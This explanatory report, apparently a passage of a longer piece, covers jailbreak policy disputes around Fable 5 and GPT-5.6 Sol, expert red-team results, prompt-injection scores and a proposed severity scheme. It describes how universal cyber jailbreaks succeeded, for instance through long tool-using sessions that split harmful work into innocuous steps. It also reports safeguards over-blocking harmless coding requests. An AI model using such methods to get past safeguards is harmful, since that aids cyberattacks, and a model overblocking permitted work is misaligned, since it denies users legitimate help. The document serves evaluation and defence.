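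The government's account also has a weak point. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said that such assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's description of CAISI's opinion, and CAISI could think the safeguards strong in general and still be concerned about one technique. But that opinion is hard to reconcile with the claim that half a dozen companies had opened up everything the safeguards were meant to protect.

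Members of Congress objected to the method as well as the decision. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, described the licence requirement as a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that no company could release a leading model if one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall it. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which gives that argument some support.

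### What the new classifier blocked

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behaviour described in the Amazon report and says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, according to the company, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

That figure covers only the reported technique. Anthropic aimed the classifier at what the model was doing, not just the wording of the prompts, so it may also stop other techniques that produce the same behaviour.

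The patch also made the product worse for ordinary users by flagging more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic spent the following months reducing false alarms. In August, it narrowed the biology classifiers, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, released in September. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them.

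Much of the behaviour in the Amazon report was therefore permitted less than three months later. The government may still have been right in June, since the abilities of rival models and of defenders had also changed. But the policy change shows how much the number of jailbreaks depends on policy, because a prompt that gets a model to find a vulnerability is a jailbreak only if the developer prohibits the answer. A test that compared Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 would have to score both against the same policy, or the newer model would look better or worse for reasons unrelated to its resistance.

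### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in two successive OpenAI models, the first of which was GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak got prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied for the test, including in settings where the model acts over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

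The institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks with tools, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, according to OpenAI's system card as recounted in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbroken model also seemed to do as well as usual on public tests of offensive security, which suggests that the jailbreaks did not make its answers less useful.

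In a separate capability test, UK AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones, and UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside and someone had directed it to attack.

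OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported and put fixes in place, according to Penligent. The company's general policy is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. These fixes probably stopped the specific attacks, but there is less reason to think they closed the routes, because the experts succeeded in every round. If OpenAI applied fixes between rounds, the experts still found another universal jailbreak after each set of fixes.

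OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, which would take a single chip about 80 years. The search may have removed many jailbreaks before they reached users, but experts could still find some. An automated search tends to keep trying variations on what has worked, so a person can come up with attacks that its designers did not think of. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* explains that OpenAI hired outside experts for this reason.

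In a jailbreak test described in the system card, OpenAI attacked the model alone, without the production filters, using long conversations in which the attacker adapts to each reply. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that it is still changing this test and that the results show only a general direction. If the model's own refusals hardly improved, most of any added protection in the product came from the safeguards around it. OpenAI says these blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before but also got in the way of some harmless users. Because some of the added blocking affected harmless use, the increase does not mean that successful jailbreaks fell tenfold.

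Resistance to prompt injection, in which the user may be the victim rather than the attacker, improved much more clearly. OpenAI tested this with known attacks only, on a scale where 1 means that every attack failed. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose from 0.423 to 0.910 on attacks through search and function calls, and from 0.649 to 1.000 on attacks through connected services, where GPT-5.5 had already scored 1.000. Averaging prompt injection and jailbreak results into a single rating would make the newest model look more resistant to its own users than it is.

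### Why FAR.AI found none

FAR.AI tested 1,500 combined techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, while UK AISI's experts repeatedly succeeded on the same model. Both results can be correct, since a failed search does not rule out jailbreaks that were not tested.

FAR.AI's attacks were fixed combinations of known techniques, while UK AISI's experts could also invent new ones, as they did for the system that took more than seven hours. An expert who meets a refusal can consider what triggered it, change one element and try again, so ten tries may teach the expert more than ten unrelated combinations would.

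The tasks also differed. FAR.AI sent individual requests, while UK AISI's jailbreaks worked in long sessions with tool use. Such sessions give an attacker more places to put text and more chances to split a harmful job into ordinary-looking steps. A defence could stop nearly all individual requests and still miss a pattern that develops over an hour of work.

Invited testers also have advantages that most outsiders don't. UK AISI had early access as OpenAI's partner, and for GPT-5.5 it used queries that OpenAI had provided. A partner probably doesn't have to worry about having its accounts suspended, but a criminal who spent several hours probing the filters would. An equally skilled attacker on the public service may therefore need more time than UK AISI did.

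Timing may explain part of the difference. UK AISI tested pre-launch versions, and OpenAI then fixed the vulnerabilities UK AISI reported. If FAR.AI tested the released product, it was attacking a system that already had those fixes.

FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for finding a universal jailbreak applies to random search, and an expert could do it for less. An expert who charged $200 an hour and succeeded in eight hours would cost $1,600. The hourly rate is invented, but even a much higher one would keep the total below $14,200. For a well-defended model, hiring an expert may therefore be cheaper than random search.

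FAR.AI's result is still useful to a company worried about casual misuse, because it suggests that someone who copies and combines known techniques is unlikely to get reliable help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's results on sustained pressure, like UK AISI's, suggest that a persistent attacker may do better.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

During the Fable 5 dispute, there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic later proposed rating jailbreaks with four scores, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scheme uses much the same criteria.

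- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on capability gain, because Haiku 4.5 could do the same, and low on breadth. It might score high on the other two criteria, because asking a model to fix the flaws in a codebase takes little skill. By the officials' account, it would score high on all four. With the scheme, both sides would have seen exactly what they disagreed about, but someone would still have had to run tests to settle the disagreement.

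Anthropic's June proposal does not include a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule could matter a great deal. If each score runs from 1 to 5, a trick that anyone can copy but that unlocks almost nothing might score 1, 1, 5 and 5, while a technique that gives a few experts a powerful new ability might score 5, 5, 1 and 1. Adding the scores would give both a total of 12, but a company would not want to treat them alike.

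Scores also go out of date. A jailbreak's score for capability gain falls when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even if the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. Its discoverability score can go from lowest to highest in an afternoon if somebody posts the technique on a forum, so a company that scores a jailbreak only once and gives it low priority could be wrong a week later.

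Developers also have a conflict of interest when they grade jailbreaks. The developer usually has the best access to the model and is the first to grade a reported jailbreak, but a high score could delay its product or, after June 2026, lead the government to intervene. Anthropic has promised to give US officials early access to its models and safeguards so that they can run their own tests, which would help if the officials publish what they find. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, where security researchers report flaws to companies, to collect reports of potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

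The criteria help compare jailbreaks from different kinds of test. The jailbreaks UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol would score high for breadth and probably for capability gain, but low for discoverability as long as only a few experts know them. Many of FAR.AI's attacks on Grok 4.5 would score high for discoverability, since a program can assemble them from public techniques. A developer would have reason to fix both kinds, but people with no special skill can already use the second.
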